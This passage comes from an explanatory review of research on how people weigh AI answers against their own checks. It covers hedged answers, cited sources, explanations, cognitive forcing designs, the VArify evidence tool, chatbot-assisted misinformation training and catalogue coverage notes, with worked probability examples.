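But Warren and colleagues report that people opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time, and suggest that the benefit may have come more from the sources' credibility than from what people read. Kim's team had also checked that the sources contained correct information, so someone who opened one after getting a wrong answer had a good chance of finding the error. Outside the laboratory, the cited page may contain the same error as the answer.

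## What else helps people give their own checks the right weight?

Besides showing sources, developers can make a model express doubt or make users think before they see the model's answer, and teachers can train people to check. To test these methods well, as with source displays, researchers have to count the right answers that people reject as well as the wrong ones they catch.

### When a model expresses doubt

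A phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" may prompt a user to check. It is also evidence that the answer is wrong, if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. Suppose 80% of the titles the lighthouse chatbot gives are real, and it hedges on 10% of the real ones and 50% of the invented ones. By Bayes' rule, the reader should be 44% sure that a hedged title is real and 88% sure that an unhedged one is. If the chatbot hedged equally often on real and invented titles, a hedge should not change her belief.

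*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which the hedges carried no information about whether an answer was right. The researchers asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let everyone search the web. Three groups also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given in July 2023, half of them wrong. One of these groups saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, the researchers hedged a random half of the answers, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

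People shown plain answers agreed with 81% of them and were accurate 64% of the time, while people shown first-person hedges agreed with 75% and were accurate 73% of the time. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. People without AI did about as well as the first-person group (74%), but mainly because the AI was wrong so often. If the AI had been right on 80% of questions and people had behaved the same way, those shown plain answers would have scored about 77% and those without AI about 75%.

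The first-person group also did better when an answer without a hedge was wrong. They got 44% of those questions right, compared with 33% in the plain group. Seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with every answer.

People spent slightly longer on questions with a first-person hedge, averaging 2.19 minutes against 2.00 on those without, but the difference could be due to chance. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again, scoring 2.91 out of 5 against 3.25 in the plain group.

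A model's hedges are more useful if it hedges more often when it is wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that models at the time rarely expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the researchers prompted them to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. Developers used human ratings to train models, and the raters tended to mark down uncertain wording, so this training may have discouraged hedging. Newer models may hedge more accurately, but a user would need to know how accurate her own model's hedges are.

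Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared several cues in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, the experiment mentioned earlier for its results on sources. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model, and half of the answers were wrong. They varied whether each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

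The table shows how each cue changed the share of answers people accepted. It also includes the results for hedges from the 2024 experiment. The last column gives discrimination (d′), calculated from these averages.

| Cue | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge | 92% → 89% | 56% → 48% | 1.26 → 1.29 |
| Impersonal hedge | 95% → 83% | 67% → 52% | 1.18 → 0.91 |
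| Explanation | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% | −0.33 → −0.17 |
| Sources | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% | −0.33 → 0.15 |
| Contradiction in the explanation | Not tested | 83% → 70% | – |

Both kinds of hedge lowered acceptance of right answers as well as wrong ones, though the first-person hedge lowered acceptance of right answers only slightly. Only sources raised acceptance of right answers while lowering acceptance of wrong ones. The d′ values are negative because people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, as the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

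People given sources spent about 11 seconds longer on a question when the model's answer was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. Most participants (189) never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open them. The opened sources were probably accurate, so some of the people who still answered wrongly may have missed the relevant passage, and others may have read it and believed the model anyway.

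A user can find a contradiction within an answer without opening a source. One answer included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Another included the claim that skin contains more water than lungs, followed by figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

People accepted about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation. They accepted 83% when the explanation was consistent and 70% when it contradicted the answer, so the contradictions did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of explaining.

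This evidence is also weaker than the evidence on sources. Kim and colleagues found the contradictions in three of the 12 wrong explanations rather than adding them, so those three answers may have been easier to doubt anyway. They suggest that software could highlight contradictions. But none of the right answers in their experiment had a contradictory explanation, so we can't tell how many right answers people would reject because of a highlighted slip in the explanation.

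Explanations may help mainly when they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Comparing the two population figures is much easier than finding them, so they meet this condition. An explanation of why a chatbot recommends a lighthouse book would not meet it, because the reader would still have to find out whether the book exists.

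### Answering first and pausing

Some designs make people stop and think before they can accept an AI's answer. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and required pauses before a diagnosis. One such design has people give their own answer before they see the AI's, which also keeps their memory independent of it.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared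 these designs with two ordinary displays that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance but did not improve overall accuracy, so people must have benefited less from the AI when it was right. The averages imply that in those cases they picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people with the ordinary displays. People without AI were still the most accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a pause.

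Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Participants who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so developers who choose designs by user ratings may pick the less protective ones.

The researchers also tested whether the designs were more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, both groups picked the right ingredient far more often with a forcing design. But only those who enjoyed effortful thinking clearly improved at the whole task, which included finding the best replacement. Their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for the others.

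Later trials have asked people to answer first and then added another form of help. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered two logic questions and estimated the contents of two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw the advice with a warning to verify it, some saw it with uncertain words highlighted, and some got guidance that left them to work out the answer themselves. A control group saw ordinary advice.

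These additions reduced overreliance, but generally by making people rely less on good advice too. The warning improved the balance on the logic questions but not on the jar task. Withholding the explicit answer helped people keep their own good answers in both tasks but took significantly more time. In some cases, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had chosen correctly. Everyone, including the control group, answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of answering first.

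What a design asks people to think about may matter more than how long it delays them. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some about both.

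Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both kinds of question was no better and may have been worse. Yet users found the questions about changing a step more helpful, so their opinions again did not match what worked. For a factual answer, a similar prompt might be "What would have to be true for your search to miss this book?", though the trial did not test such questions.

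Forcing designs can also fail. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing designs made people defer more to automated advice. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors. People may soon start clicking through a pause that comes before every answer, and most of these trials were too short to show whether they do.

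Answering first also helps only when people have some idea of the answer. If the lighthouse reader has never heard of a book's author, a guessed name would be useless as a check, and she might still defend it. A design for factual questions would therefore need to let people leave the first answer blank.

### Inspecting and repairing a search

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) combined a pause with evidence for food scientists to inspect. The system answers questions using FoodAtlas, a database that links foods to chemicals and chemicals to diseases. Software extracted these links from more than 155,000 scientific papers, so some of the links are wrong.

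Before designing VArify, the researchers watched five students use an ordinary chatbot with tables of evidence beside it. The students tended to read the answer and then look for matching entries, and one skipped the check when the answer fitted her expectations. VArify therefore hides its answer until users tick a box confirming that they have reviewed a summary of the evidence and a diagram of the links. They can also open the source sentence behind a link, remove evidence or correct the search, and then generate a new answer.

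In a study of six food scientists, one participant found surprisingly little evidence on foods and heart disease. The system had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition, and it found more once the participant changed the search to "heart diseases". The first search was a poor test of whether the evidence existed, and a user who could see only its results might have given it far too much weight.

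The same participant doubted a link stating that blueberries contain curcumin, a chemical found in turmeric. The source sentence described an experiment in which researchers had injected curcumin into blueberries, so it did not support the claim that the database seemed to confirm.

These cases show how seeing inside a search can help a user decide how much weight to give its result. They don't show that VArify improves reliance overall, because the study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. It also didn't measure how much time VArify added. One participant found the delayed answer confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box that revealed it.

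A language model writes the summary that users read during the pause, so the summary may omit something important and direct their attention away from it. Users may also make bad corrections by removing good evidence that conflicts with what they already believe. All six participants had at least three years of experience in food science. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that if the system misses a fact and the user doesn't know it either, nothing on the screen will alert her.

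### Does practice with an AI teach people to check?

People might become better at checking by watching an AI do it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 67 people. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that searched the web and argued for the right verdict, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

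Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But people's accuracy at the start of a session, before they used the chatbot, did not improve over the month. It was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy on the new items at the end of a session fell by 15.3 points over the same period, entirely because people became worse at spotting fakes.

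This is good evidence that the conversations did not teach a lasting skill, but much weaker evidence that they damaged an existing one. No group judged news for a month without AI, so boredom with the task could also explain a decline. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been tired by the end of a session, which would fit their partial recovery by the next one.

Participants' own accounts were more favourable. The researchers classified 18 of them as sceptical at first and later more confident in the AI. One first said the AI had taught them nothing, but later credited it with teaching them to compare sources. Another noticed that the chatbot had done the comparing and admitted, "I was fairly passive in this process".

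The chatbot was also unusually safe to rely on, because the researchers had removed six of the original 55 items that the system misjudged. When participants began with the wrong verdict, they changed it in 81% of conversations, and when they began with the right one, they kept it in 99%. This is close to ideal reliance on an AI that is nearly always right, but the conversations gave participants almost no practice at noticing when an AI is wrong.

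Some conversational strategies may teach people more than others. People whose chatbot asked more guiding questions were better at spotting fakes alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), though slightly worse during the conversation. But they were also better beforehand (0.46), so people who were already good at the task may have been asked more of these questions. The researchers examined 21 strategies, so some correlations would probably have appeared by chance.

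A course in checking should therefore make trainees run the searches themselves on a mixture of right and wrong AI answers, then tell them which were which. The mixture would need to include right answers that a search fails to confirm, because trainees who saw empty searches only for invented books would learn to treat every empty search as proof that a book doesn't exist. The course should also test trainees later, without help and on new questions, because both their performance with the AI and their sense of having learned can mislead.

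### Telling people how good their check is

None of these trials told people how often their check would find an item that exists. Telling them might help, but there is no direct evidence for this yet. For example, when a search finds nothing, a catalogue could show a note such as "We list about 95% of published books, but few pamphlets."

The earlier calculation supports this. When the lighthouse reader finds nothing in a catalogue that finds 95% of real books, she should be 17% sure that the chatbot's title is real. If she thought the catalogue found only half of them, she would be 67% sure and would probably believe the chatbot. When she finds nothing in an archive that finds 30% of real items, she should be 74% sure, but if she thought the archive was nearly complete, she would reject a title that is probably real. Yazan and colleagues count a similar mistake, an indiscriminate preference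 for web search over a chatbot, as underreliance.

A general warning about AI would lower her belief in both cases. A note about coverage should lower it after she searches the good catalogue and raise it after she searches the patchy archive, so it could help her tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose she looks up 1,000 of the chatbot's titles in the catalogue and another 1,000 in the archive, and 80% of each set are real. The table shows how many titles she would judge correctly.

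| Rule | Good catalogue | Patchy archive | Total of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always believe the chatbot | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Always believe the search | 958 | 438 | 1,396 |
| Believe the search only in the good catalogue | 958 | 800 | 1,758 |

Such a note would take seconds to read, but an accurate one may be hard to write. A library may not know what share of all books it lists, or how that share varies by kind of book. The figure also assumes a competent search, but a user who misspells the title will miss a book the catalogue lists. Lee and colleagues left an overall certainty score out of VArify for a related reason, because a single figure could make the system seem more reliable than it was.

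Users may also misread "We list 95% of books" as "there is a 95% chance that this book doesn't exist". That chance also depends on how often the chatbot is right. Kim and colleagues (2024) note that even experts often misinterpret numerical statements of uncertainty. A verbal explanation might work better, such as the Michigan librarian's explanation of where a real article would appear. Or the catalogue could include a suggestion to try the test described earlier, looking up books already known to be real.

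A trial could show everyone the same chatbot answer and a catalogue search that found nothing. One group would be shown a search of a nearly complete catalogue and the other a search of a patchy one, and half of each group would also see a note about the catalogue's coverage. If people understood the notes, then compared with people who saw no note, they would believe the chatbot less when the catalogue was nearly complete and more when it was patchy. If they believed it less in both cases, the notes would be working only as a warning.
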